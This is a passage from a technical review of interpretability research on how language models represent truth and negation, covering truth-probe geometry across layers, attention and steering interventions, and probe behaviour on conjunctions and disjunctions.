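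This failure could occur even if $t_G$ is not a mixture. After some small talk, the last token may hold little information about a claim made several sentences earlier, and the closing request may restore that information. But the failure still limits what we can conclude about $t_G$ in general from the success on the 52 scenarios.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed TTPD's truth direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder had 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the truth direction, and again by how strongly each affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance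 would give fewer than one.

They then removed features while the model answered under an instruction to deceive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%. All the outputs were still valid "True" or "False" answers.

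Part of this contrast is due to selection, since one group consists of features already known to affect the answer. The low figure for the probe-only features is more informative, because it suggests that much of what aligns with the truth direction has little to do with the model's answers, as one would expect if that direction were a mixture. However, the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, so any direction, mixture or not, must overlap with many of them. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

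### More than two dimensions

How many directions truth needs depends on what varies in the data. Suppose the statements differ in language as well as polarity, with $l = +1$ for English and $l = -1$ for German. The general form is then

$$x = \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P + \tau l\, t_L + \tau s l\, t_{PL},$$

apart from noise and the offsets that centring removes. Each further two-valued property can double the number of terms. The German sentences in Bürger and colleagues' component analysis were a test of the last two terms, which turned out to be small. Their result doesn't cover properties that stayed constant.

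The third direction that *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* found in Llama-2 is the negation direction, so it is not an extra truth dimension in this sense. Subject matter is a better candidate. Using only affirmative sentences, Vicidomini fitted separate truth axes to different categories of fact in 14 models and compared how each model's axes were arranged relative to one another. Agreement between the arrangements was positive in all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after a correction for measurement noise. If the axes differed only because of estimation error, we would not expect the models to agree on how they differ.

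Another of Vicidomini's comparisons is less convincing as evidence about how many dimensions truth has. On a mixture of two datasets, the main direction of the true-false differences had an AUROC of 0.638, while an ordinary linear probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the gap to truth information that a single axis can't hold, but a linear probe also reads a single direction. The gap shows that the direction with the largest differences isn't the one that best separates true from false, which can happen even if truth has only one dimension.

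*From Directions to Cones* (2025) finds several orthogonal directions that each steer the model's answers between true and false. These directions all affect behaviour, but they may not all represent truth, since a direction can also change the answer by simply making the word "True" more likely.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. Classifiers that recognise correct answers on one task did not transfer to others, and mixtures of probes and tasks did not solve the problem. Azizian suggests the likely reason is that activations from different tasks form clearly separated clusters.

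Tasks can share a truth direction even when probes fail to transfer between them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes trained on plain statements reversed on negated ones even though $t_G$ worked for both, and finding $t_G$ required negated training data. The failure of the mixtures is stronger evidence against a shared direction, because those probes were trained on several tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, however, trained one probe on several types of truth and lying together, and it scored high on each of them, so at least those types share a direction.

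## How the treatment of negation changes from layer to layer

Most of the measurements so far come from a single layer of each model, but the layer matters. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for plain and negated city sentences at several depths, centring each set separately. In early layers, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions in the two sets, so true negated sentences lay on the same side as false plain ones. Deeper in the model, the two directions were at right angles. In still later layers they aligned, so the true sentences in both sets lay on the same side.

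This sequence follows the three regimes of the two-direction model, in which $t_P$ is first much longer than $t_G$, then equal to it in length, and finally much shorter. So the axes can appear to rotate even if $t_G$ and $t_P$ keep their directions and only their relative lengths change.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers compute something like close association, and that later layers compute a more abstract feature and make it more prominent. They saw a similar progression with model size when they tested sentences with "larger" and sentences with "smaller". LLaMA-2-7B's activations grouped by wording, such as the presence of "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences separated along opposite directions for the two sets, and in LLaMA-2-70B they separated along a common direction.

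This evidence consists of plots and includes no measured angles. Marks and Tegmark also wrote that their qualitative results held across a wide range of middle layers. Yet their plot of city sentences at right angles comes from layer 12, while most of their work on that model used layer 15.

### Measurements at every layer

Poulis and colleagues measured the sequence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probes were nearly perfect on plain city sentences from layer 4 onwards, but gave reversed answers on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. Probes trained and tested on negated sentences also scored almost perfectly from early on, so using only those probes would have hidden the reversal.

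They then measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction. If these shares are proportional to squared length and the directions are orthogonal, the shares also determine the angle between the plain and negated truth directions.

| Layer | Share of $t_P$ | Share of $t_G$ | Implied cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ | Predicted result on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | −0.58 | reversed |
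| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 | chance |
| middle layers | declining | dominant | positive | correct |

At layer 7, $t_P$ is about 1.95 times as long as $t_G$, close to the earlier reversed case, where it was twice as long. True and false negated sentences should then lie 58% as far apart along the probe's direction as plain ones, but in the reverse order. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.999 on plain sentences and the scatter is the same in both sets, its AUROC on negated ones should be about 0.04. This agrees well with the measured value near 0, although the formula describes mass-mean probes and Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression.

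They describe the early probes as capturing surface features, mainly sentence polarity. But polarity can't explain the probes' scores on the training sentences, which were all affirmative, because a probe that detected only polarity would score 0.5 on them. Wording probably doesn't explain the scores either, judging by the word-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?*. So by layer 4, the model must already have retrieved some information about which city goes with which country. The early probes don't capture the effect of "not" on that information.

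Poulis and colleagues also compared the probes' directions across layers. Early probes pointed in different directions, while late ones were more alike, with a sharp transition in the middle layers. The researchers interpret this as convergence on a stable truth direction. Late layers should be somewhat similar anyway, because each layer adds to the residual stream, and whatever layer 15 writes there remains at layer 25 unless a layer in between cancels it.

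### The two-dimensional subspace as a stage in processing

Bürger and colleagues found their two-dimensional subspace at layer 12 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, about where the two shares are equal. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the subspace as a passing stage rather than a universal property of truth directions.

The balance between the two directions does depend on the layer. At layer 7 or in the middle layers, Bürger and colleagues would have found one direction dominating the other. But they claimed universality across models, which would still hold if each model went through a similar transition. The share of variance along $t_P$ can also fall without the direction disappearing. If $t_P$ kept a length of 2 while $t_G$ grew from 1 to 4, $t_P$ would fall from 80% to 20% of their combined variance. Later layers may therefore still represent the core statement's truth,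 or the association between its terms, alongside the truth of the whole sentence.

Because of this transition, plain training sentences may be enough for a probe at a later layer. Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their comparison for a similar reason, although they attributed the agreement between plain and general truth directions to the model's capability. They also reported that TTPD and a mass-mean probe gave similar outputs on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a given passage. This similarity doesn't support their reason, because their mass-mean probe was trained on both plain and negated statements, and with an equal mix it would recover $t_G$ regardless of the length of $t_P$.

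It is less clear how many models go through the whole sequence. Poulis and colleagues also probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it, and report strong transfer among plain, negated and conjoined city sentences in all four models. This result covers only the end of the sequence, so it doesn't show whether transfer starts out reversed. The variance shares are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only.

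Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, provide indirect evidence on timing. They trained probes on plain and negated statements together to predict a model's "True" or "False" answer. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortly after the layer where $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A probe trained on both polarities needs a clear $t_G$, but $t_G$ doesn't have to be longer than $t_P$, so the peak in Gemma doesn't establish an earlier reversal there.

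LLaMA-2-13B is the largest model in which the studies covered here tracked plain and negated statements across layers. Their results for 70-billion-parameter models each come from one selected layer. It is not known whether current models, which are far more capable, show the same sequence.

### Earlier results from single layers

If negation takes effect gradually across layers, some of the failures described earlier may come from probing too early a layer. The table lists results for probes trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones, ordered by the relative depth of the probed layer.

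| Model | Study | Layer read | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Bao and colleagues | 13 of 40 | above chance on 4 of 6 topics |
| Llama-2-7B | Bao and colleagues | 12 of 32 | above chance on 0 of 6 topics |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bao and colleagues | 12 of 32 | above chance on 4 of 6 topics |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Bao and colleagues | 33 of 80 | above chance on 5 of 6 topics |
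| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Vicidomini | 14 of 28 | reversed |
| OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Laubrock | about 21 of 32 | reversed |
| The same two models after fine-tuning | Laubrock | about 21 of 32 | above chance |
| LLaMA 30b | Levinstein and Herrmann | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 | mostly below chance |

Depth alone doesn't explain these results, since several reversals occur deeper than the successes. Bao and colleagues read the representations in all their models at 33% to 41% of the depth, so large differences in relative depth don't explain why their models differ. Small differences in when each model applies the negation could still matter in that range.

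The plots that Bao and colleagues used to choose their layers are better evidence for a link with capability, because they cover every layer. They show the ratio of the separation between true and false statements to the spread within each class. This ratio is high only where $t_G$ is prominent, because $t_P$ cancels in the pooled data. It had a clear peak in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-2-7B, it had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary, and the other five topics showed little separation at any layer. This suggests that $t_G$ never became prominent in the weaker model, though differences in wording between plain, negated and compound statements could also lower the ratio.

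The reversals deep in other models support the same conclusion. Vicidomini chose layer 14 because true and false affirmative statements separated well there, but that doesn't show whether the model has applied "not" by that layer. Levinstein and Herrmann's results are harder to compare with the others because their probes, statements and choice of token all differed, but they are a reason not to assume that the last layers of any model will represent negation correctly.

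Laubrock also tested which layers fine-tuning had changed, by joining the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version. The scores below are $d'$ for the models' own answers on negated statements.

| Layers taken from the base model | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| none (fine-tuned model) | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| first 8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| first 16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
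| all (base model) | 0.63 | −0.87 |

The improvement depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, which include the layers where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's treatment of negation goes from reversed to correct. The differences between models and between layers may therefore both reflect how completely a model has combined the fact with "not" by the layer a probe reads.

### Instructions to judge correctness

In most of these tests the model reads only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the end. Probes trained on these activations pointed in much the same direction as probes trained with other instructions to judge truth, but in a different direction from probes trained on the bare statement. They also trained probes on plain or negated sentences without the instruction and tested them on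 the same kind of sentence with it. Performance dropped at a few layers and then recovered.

Transfer between plain and negated sentences was already high without the instruction at the four layers compared (15, 20, 25 and 30), so the instruction had little room to improve it. The instruction made a larger difference to probes trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", which then transferred almost perfectly to the plain, negated and conjoined city sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The equations contain no "not", so negated training examples aren't always necessary. A probe ranks both plain and negated sentences correctly only if $t_G$ contributes more to its scores than $t_P$ does. In the Gemma models, however, the instruction mainly helped probes trained on counting statements.

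The effect seems to require both a request to judge the statement and a token after the statement where the model can prepare its judgment. Control prompts that replaced the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." changed the probes' directions less than the question did and didn't produce the gain in transfer. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the directions were again close to those for bare statements. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference.

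An instruction doesn't ensure that a model applies negation. Laubrock's prompts also asked whether the statement was true, but probes trained on plain sentences still reversed on negated ones in both base models. The base models did answer better on negated statements when the question came before the statement, with a $d'$ of 0.80 rather than −0.14 for OLMo and −0.88 rather than −2.13 for Apertus. Knowing the task while reading the statement may help these models, though the wording of the two prompts also differed slightly.

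### Whether core truth comes first

The early lead of $t_P$ is consistent with a core-first account, in which a model evaluates the core statement and then applies the negation, but it is equally consistent with an early feature for association or text probability. Even if the early feature represents the truth of the core statement, the order in which two features become readable doesn't show that the model computes one from the other. A model might use an early association for some other purpose and compute the truth of the negated sentence separately, over more layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B can represent a negated phrase such as "not gas" directly, which doesn't necessarily involve judging the core statement.

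A probe that reads a single token also can't distinguish a result computed in a late layer from one computed earlier at another token and moved there later. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo into the base model, either at the statement's own tokens or at the tokens after it. At layer 12, copying at the statement's tokens reproduced 82% of the improvement in the answers, and copying at the later tokens reproduced 37%. By layer 16, the figures were 33% and 97%. The two can add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate test. A probe reading only the end of the prompt would have detected much of this change several layers after it appeared at the statement's tokens.

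An intervention could distinguish the core-first account from these alternatives. If the model derives the truth of the whole sentence from the feature along $t_P$, then reversing the activation's component along $t_P$ at layer 7 should also reverse its component along $t_G$ at layer 20. If the two develop independently, the later component should hardly change.

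## Interventions that trace how a model processes "not"

A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Marks could read "Alice" XOR "not" from LLaMA-2-13B almost perfectly, although the model had no evident use for it. Researchers test what a model uses by changing something inside it while it processes a sentence and checking whether its output changes.

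### Patching, blocked attention and the logit lens

Patching, which Marks and Tegmark used to choose the token to probe, inserts an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and on the same prompt with "indeed" in place of "not". If inserting an activation from the "indeed" run into the "not" run changes the answer from "dog" to "frog", the replaced activation carried information about "not" that the answer depended on. In a stricter version, path patching, the researcher replaces only the output of attention at chosen layers. At all other layers the model must attend to the same tokens as before, so the change can't take effect by redirecting attention there.

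Another option is to block attention. Zhou and colleagues let the prompt's last token attend only to itself and the first token, a start marker with no content. In the six models they studied, those two tokens already received 64% to 80% of the last token's attention, so this restriction should disturb the model less than deleting the attention output would.

The logit lens is a way of reading the model's components and doesn't change anything. Each layer adds the output of its attention, $a_i$, and the output of its feed-forward part, $m_i$, which processes every token separately. With $e$ for the token's initial vector, the final activation is

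$$h = e + \sum_i (a_i + m_i).$$

The model converts $h$ into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because $h$ is a sum, one can apply the same conversion to a single $a_i$ or $m_i$ to see which tokens that term makes more or less likely. The result is exact only if the final normalization step stays fixed.

Interventions can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the model's behavior under those conditions may be uninformative. If blocking a component lowers performance, this shows that the answer depended on the component, but not what the component computes.

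### Wrong answers from models that respond to "not"

Researchers knew by 2020 that language models often ignore negation. Zhou and colleagues cite Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, who argued that year that pre-training doesn't teach negation well enough. Zhou and colleagues also cite later work that found some models of the period did respond to "not" when they had enough context.

To see what happens inside newer models, they built 162 questions, half by hand and half with GPT-4, and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one answer is correct for the positive prompt ("frog") and another for the negated prompt ("dog"). Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer has the higher of the two logits, so guessing gives 50%. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding "not" shifts the difference between the two logits, by any amount,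 towards the answer to the negated prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, positive (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, late attention blocked (%) | Blocked from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
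| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

All six are base models with roughly 7 billion parameters. They nearly always respond to "not" in the right direction, but often not strongly enough. Sensitivity is a lenient measure. If "frog" led "dog" by 6 logits on the positive prompt and by 5.9 on the negated one, the pair would count as a success, even though "frog" would still be about 365 times as probable as "dog" on the negated prompt.

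Blocking attention at the last token from some layer onwards improved every model's accuracy on negated prompts. Late attention therefore promotes the answer that would be right without "not". Zhou and colleagues call this a shortcut and think it reflects associations, such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog". They conclude that the models can process negation but shortcuts often override the result.

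The size of the improvement supports only part of this conclusion. Blocking late attention closes between 22% and 41% of the gap between negated and positive accuracy, and the models still answer about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues report results for each model's best starting layer, chosen on the same prompts. But blocking everything after a certain layer is crude, and they note that blocking a narrower range might work better.

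An accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models guess on negated prompts. To test this, Zhou and colleagues examined OLMo-2 at successive points in its pre-training. Negated accuracy dropped sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it near 50%, so the early model must have systematically preferred the un-negated answer, and it was already sensitive to "not". The curves are consistent with shortcuts forming early in training, but they track answers rather than attention, so they don't show when the late attention took on its present role.

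### The route through Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues traced the effect of "not" in Llama-3.1-8B from the negated phrase to the answer. They write the phrase as "not Y", where Y might be "an amphibian".

In the first step, attention copies information about "not" to the last token of Y. By layer 4, a linear classifier at that token can tell almost perfectly whether the prompt is negated. The classifier uses a negation direction, which shows that "not" is present but doesn't show that the model has worked out what "not an amphibian" means. Poulis and colleagues found reversed truth probes at layers 4 to 10 in the instruct version of this model, so a model can evidently represent "not" before applying it.

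The combined meaning reaches the end of the prompt through attention near layer 14. When Zhou and colleagues blocked the last token's attention in a few adjacent layers at a time, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply if the blocked layers were around 14, rose if they were around 17, where the shortcuts are, and hardly changed if they were much later. Path patching also pointed to the middle layers, and both methods gave similar results in Mistral-7B.

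The logit lens gives an idea of what the attention near layer 14 outputs. When Y is "gas", the output promotes "solid". For "in Asia" it promotes "America", and for "located near the ocean" it promotes "inland". These words describe what "not Y" means, and the model can then use that description to find an answer, which may be a different word.

The feed-forward parts of roughly layers 17 to 25 do the last step. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break their outputs into features and looked for features that favoured the negated answer. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one such feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". This is the least certain part of the account, because they inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features of this kind in only eight.

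### Construction and suppression

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. It could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable animals, which Zhou and colleagues call construction. Or it could start from all animals and make the amphibians less likely, which they call suppression.

To compare construction and suppression, Zhou and colleagues took the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B from layers 10 to 18 on the negated prompts and had another language model label the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words at each layer. In more than 80% of examples, at least one promoted word was related to "not Y". In more than 30%, at least one suppressed word was related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. They conclude that the model does both and that construction is more important.

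The 80% and the 30% are hard to compare. One matching word among about 90 is enough to count, and many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so chance matches are more likely for construction. The labels also cover only negated prompts. "Solid" might be among the promoted words for "gas" even without "not", because the two words are closely associated. Counting matches on the positive prompts would show how often this happens.

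The count can also miss one form of suppression. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Attention heads are the parallel units that make up each attention layer, and one head in layer 31 normally attends to "Spain" and promotes "Madrid". When the model avoided the original answer, "not" had reduced this head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. The head then promotes "Madrid" less but doesn't push it down, so "Madrid" may not appear among the suppressed words.

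Yoon and colleagues also found feed-forward neurons that promote a replacement, which resembles construction, but these neurons tended to favour the same replacements whatever the original answer was. If "Paris" is the usual replacement among cities, the model can answer the question about Spain correctly without working out what "not the capital of Spain" covers, but it will tend to fail on the question about France. Consistent with this, in one comparison Gemma 3 12B changed its answer under negation in 53.2% of cases when its most frequent replacement differed from the original answer, and in only 34.2% when the two were the same.

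The mechanism is still present when the model fails, but the head in layer 31 reduced its attention only from 38.1% to 17.2%, a smaller drop than in the successes. Yoon and colleagues strengthened each part of the mechanism in the failed cases. Removing what the selected heads retrieved from words like "Spain" changed only 5.1% of the wrong answers. Doubling the effect of "not" on the selected neurons changed 41.4%. These failures therefore seem to result more from weak promotion of an alternative than from incomplete suppression.

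These failures also occur in recent models. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models and found that, depending on the model, 37% to 71% of correct answers stayed the same after the question was negated. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates probably exaggerate how often models misread "not" in ordinary sentences, because such questions are unusual and a model may take the "not" for a mistake.

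### Attention heads in GPT-2

The evidence from an older and much smaller model is harder to interpret. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, compared 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Their score is the log probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log probability after the negated text:

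$$\text{NES} = \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{negated}).$$

Patching activations from affirmative sentences into negated ones had the largest effect in a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling the most influential heads raised the score on the study's own test sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". It slightly lowered the score on xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, from 0.762 to 0.755. Inserting those heads' activations from the affirmative sentences raised the score on both sets, to 0.764 on xNot360.

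Al Mofael and colleagues treat a higher score as weaker handling of negation. On that reading, the heads help with negation in the test sentences but slightly hinder it in xNot360. Their proposed explanation implies the opposite. They suggest that the heads favour affirmative statements in the test sentences, so disabling them could help the model handle "not", and that the same heads strengthen cues like "not" in xNot360.

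Al Mofael and colleagues' interpretation of the score is doubtful. A model that handles "not" correctly should make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which would give a positive score. They would count that as a failure. They report a 100% failure rate for sentences about capitals, with an average score of 2.04, which means that "not" typically cut the target's probability to about an eighth. That is the right response if the affirmative sentences are true.

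The xNot360 result is also too small to be strong evidence, since a change of 0.007 alters the ratio of the two probabilities by less than 1%. The remaining evidence suggests that a few heads in the middle of GPT-2 Small carry some of the difference between affirmative and negated sentences. Disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect.

### Steering along a negation direction

Another kind of intervention adds a fixed direction to the activations. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a negation direction as the average difference between the activations of 150 negated sentences and those of their affirmative versions. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at one layer while a model processed a sentence it had to translate.

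In six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, adding the direction to English sentences negated the translation in 87% to 99% of cases. Subtracting it from negated sentences made the translation affirmative in 77% to 95% of cases. Random directions typically had no effect. The English direction also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, although adding negation worked in only 48% of cases for the worst combination of model and language.

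The direction also affects negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with an antonym or a negative prefix, as in "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want".

These experiments show that the models use the negation direction to interpret a sentence, even though centring removes that direction from the data for truth probes. The experiments don't show whether the direction also changes the truth value that a model assigns to the sentence.

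### Steering along truth directions

In the steering experiments on Spanish sentences described earlier, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations at each statement's last word and full stop along a probe's direction to change the model's judgment of truth. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ over a set of statements, and $D^*$ the same average after the shift. The effect of making false statements look true is

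$$\frac{D^*_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises $D$ for the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. The effect in the other direction is calculated the same way.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
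| plain cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| plain cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| plain and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| plain and negated cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| plain and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, mass-mean directions had much larger effects than the other probes' directions, although all the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark conclude that mass-mean probing finds directions that matter more to the model's answers.

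Part of this advantage comes from the size of the shift. They scaled each direction $\theta$ so that, according to the probe, adding it turns the average false training statement into the average true one. This requires

$$\theta \cdot \theta = \theta \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The length of $\theta$ is therefore the length of $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ times the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. For a mass-mean probe the angle is zero, so the shift is as long as $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. A logistic regression direction at 60 degrees to the difference of means gives a shift half as long. Comparing shifts of equal length would show how much of the advantage is due to direction alone.

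Comparing the two mass-mean probes avoids this problem and gives evidence about the two directions behind the reversals. In the truth-and-polarity model, the probe trained on plain cities shifts activations by $2t_G + 2t_P$, while the probe trained on both polarities shifts them by only $2t_G$. In LLaMA-2-13B, the effect was slightly larger without the $2t_P$ term, for both true and false statements. This suggests that the model's answer depends on $t_G$ at these positions and that adding $t_P$ does not strengthen the effect.

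I put little weight on such small differences, especially since the directions come from city sentences and the test uses Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-70B, leaving out $t_P$ made a larger difference for false statements, a rise from 0.58 to 0.81. Steering with $t_P$ alone would be a more direct test.

A direction that classifies many kinds of statements well may still steer a model poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, intervening along a general truth direction made a model slightly less truthful on factual questions, probably because the direction also included variation related to sycophancy. Most directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more truthful.

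### The missing link between "not" and $t_G$

None of these studies shows how the mechanism for "not" affects $t_G$. Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues had models supply an answer rather than judge a statement. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" isn't yet true or false, and a model can continue it with "dog" without evaluating any claim. Marks and Tegmark studied judgments of truth but steered only statements without "not". Other interventions on truth directions, such as those in *From Directions to Cones* and those on premises in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), don't trace how "not" changes the truth value either.

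In Llama-3.1-8B, attention near layer 14 carries the meaning of "not Y" to the end of the prompt, and in the instruct version, truth probes stop reversing in the middle layers. These depths are compatible, but the two results may be unrelated, because they concern different tokens and many things happen in a model's middle layers.

Existing methods could test the connection. One could add a negation direction to the early activations of "The city of Paris is in France" and measure the components along $t_G$ and $t_P$ at the full stop several layers later. If the model combines the negation with the core statement's truth, the $t_G$ component should reverse while the $t_P$ component stays the same. One could also block the attention near layer 14 while the model judges a negated statement, and check whether the statement's $t_G$ component shrinks or reverses.

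Doan and colleagues come closest to making this connection, because their models have to decide whether a claim is true given an assumption. They intervene on whether the two polarities agree, using a part of the activation learned from sentences with "did not". The intervention worked at least 98.3% of the time when transferred to "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that", so it probably doesn't depend on the word "not".

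Doan and colleagues also tested whether models combine two quantities: whether the polarities agree and whether the two sentences describe the same event. They started from prompts where the events differ, so the right answer is "undetermined", and tried to make Qwen3-8B answer "true" or "false". Changing only one quantity produced the intended answer in at most 2.8% of cases. Changing both produced it in 98.5% of cases for "true" and 92.3% for "false". The two parts of the activation therefore jointly determine the answer. But the model can find that answer by comparing the two sentences, without knowing any facts about the world. Doan and colleagues also did not measure $t_G$.

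## Probes tested on conjunctions, disjunctions and counting statements

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained only on single statements also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained their four types of probe on plain and negated statements about six topics, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the plain statements. Every fact in the test sentences also occurred in the training data, so only the combinations were new.

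All the probes scored above 0.5 AUROC on both conjunctions and disjunctions. On three topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary), they did noticeably worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

The success on conjunctions agrees with the results of Poulis and colleagues, who found strong transfer from plain to conjoined city sentences. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth direction for conjunctions accounts for 29% of the total variance in the activations, compared with 17% for the plain sentences.

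In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the representations of true and false conjunctions separate at later layers than those of true and false single statements. They suggest that the model builds its understanding in stages. But the delay would also occur if the model never combined the two truth values, because information about the first claim has to reach the last token from earlier in the sentence, and this can happen only after the model has retrieved the first fact.

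### A probe that only counts true parts

Imagine a probe whose score is the number of true claims in a sentence, whatever the connective.

| Sentence | Score | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France and Osaka is in Japan. | 2 | true |
| Lyon is in France and Osaka is in Peru. | 1 | false |
| Lyon is in Poland and Osaka is in Peru. | 0 | false |
| Lyon is in France or Osaka is in Japan. | 2 | true |
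| Lyon is in France or Osaka is in Peru. | 1 | true |
| Lyon is in Poland or Osaka is in Peru. | 0 | false |

Every true sentence scores higher than every false one with the same connective, so the probe has an AUROC of 1 on each set even though it does not distinguish "and" from "or".

Pooling the two sets barely exposes it. Suppose half of each set is true, and that within each set the possible combinations of truth values are equally common among the true sentences and among the false ones. True conjunctions all score 2. Of the true disjunctions, one third score 2 and two thirds score 1. In the pooled data, then, two thirds of the true sentences score 2 and one third score 1. By the same reasoning, one third of the false sentences score 1 and two thirds score 0. A true sentence fails to outrank a false one only when both score 1, which happens in $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$ of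 pairs. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so the result is

$$1 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac19 = \tfrac{17}{18} \approx 0.94.$$

In each of Marks and Tegmark's sets, $\sqrt2 - 1$ of the statements, or about 41%, have one true and one false part. The counting probe would score $1 - 0.414^2/2 \approx 0.91$ on the pooled sets.

Only these mixed sentences show that the probe ignores the connective. The probe gives them all a score of 1, so its AUROC on them alone is 0.5. But testing only on mixed sentences is also flawed. Every mixed disjunction is true and every mixed conjunction is false, so a probe that only detected the word "or" would get a perfect AUROC. The table below gives the AUROC of several hypothetical probes on sentences sampled the way Marks and Tegmark sampled theirs.

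| What the probe reads | Conjunctions | Disjunctions | Both sets pooled | Mixed sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of true parts | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| truth of the first part | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| whether both parts are true | 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| whether the connective is "or" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
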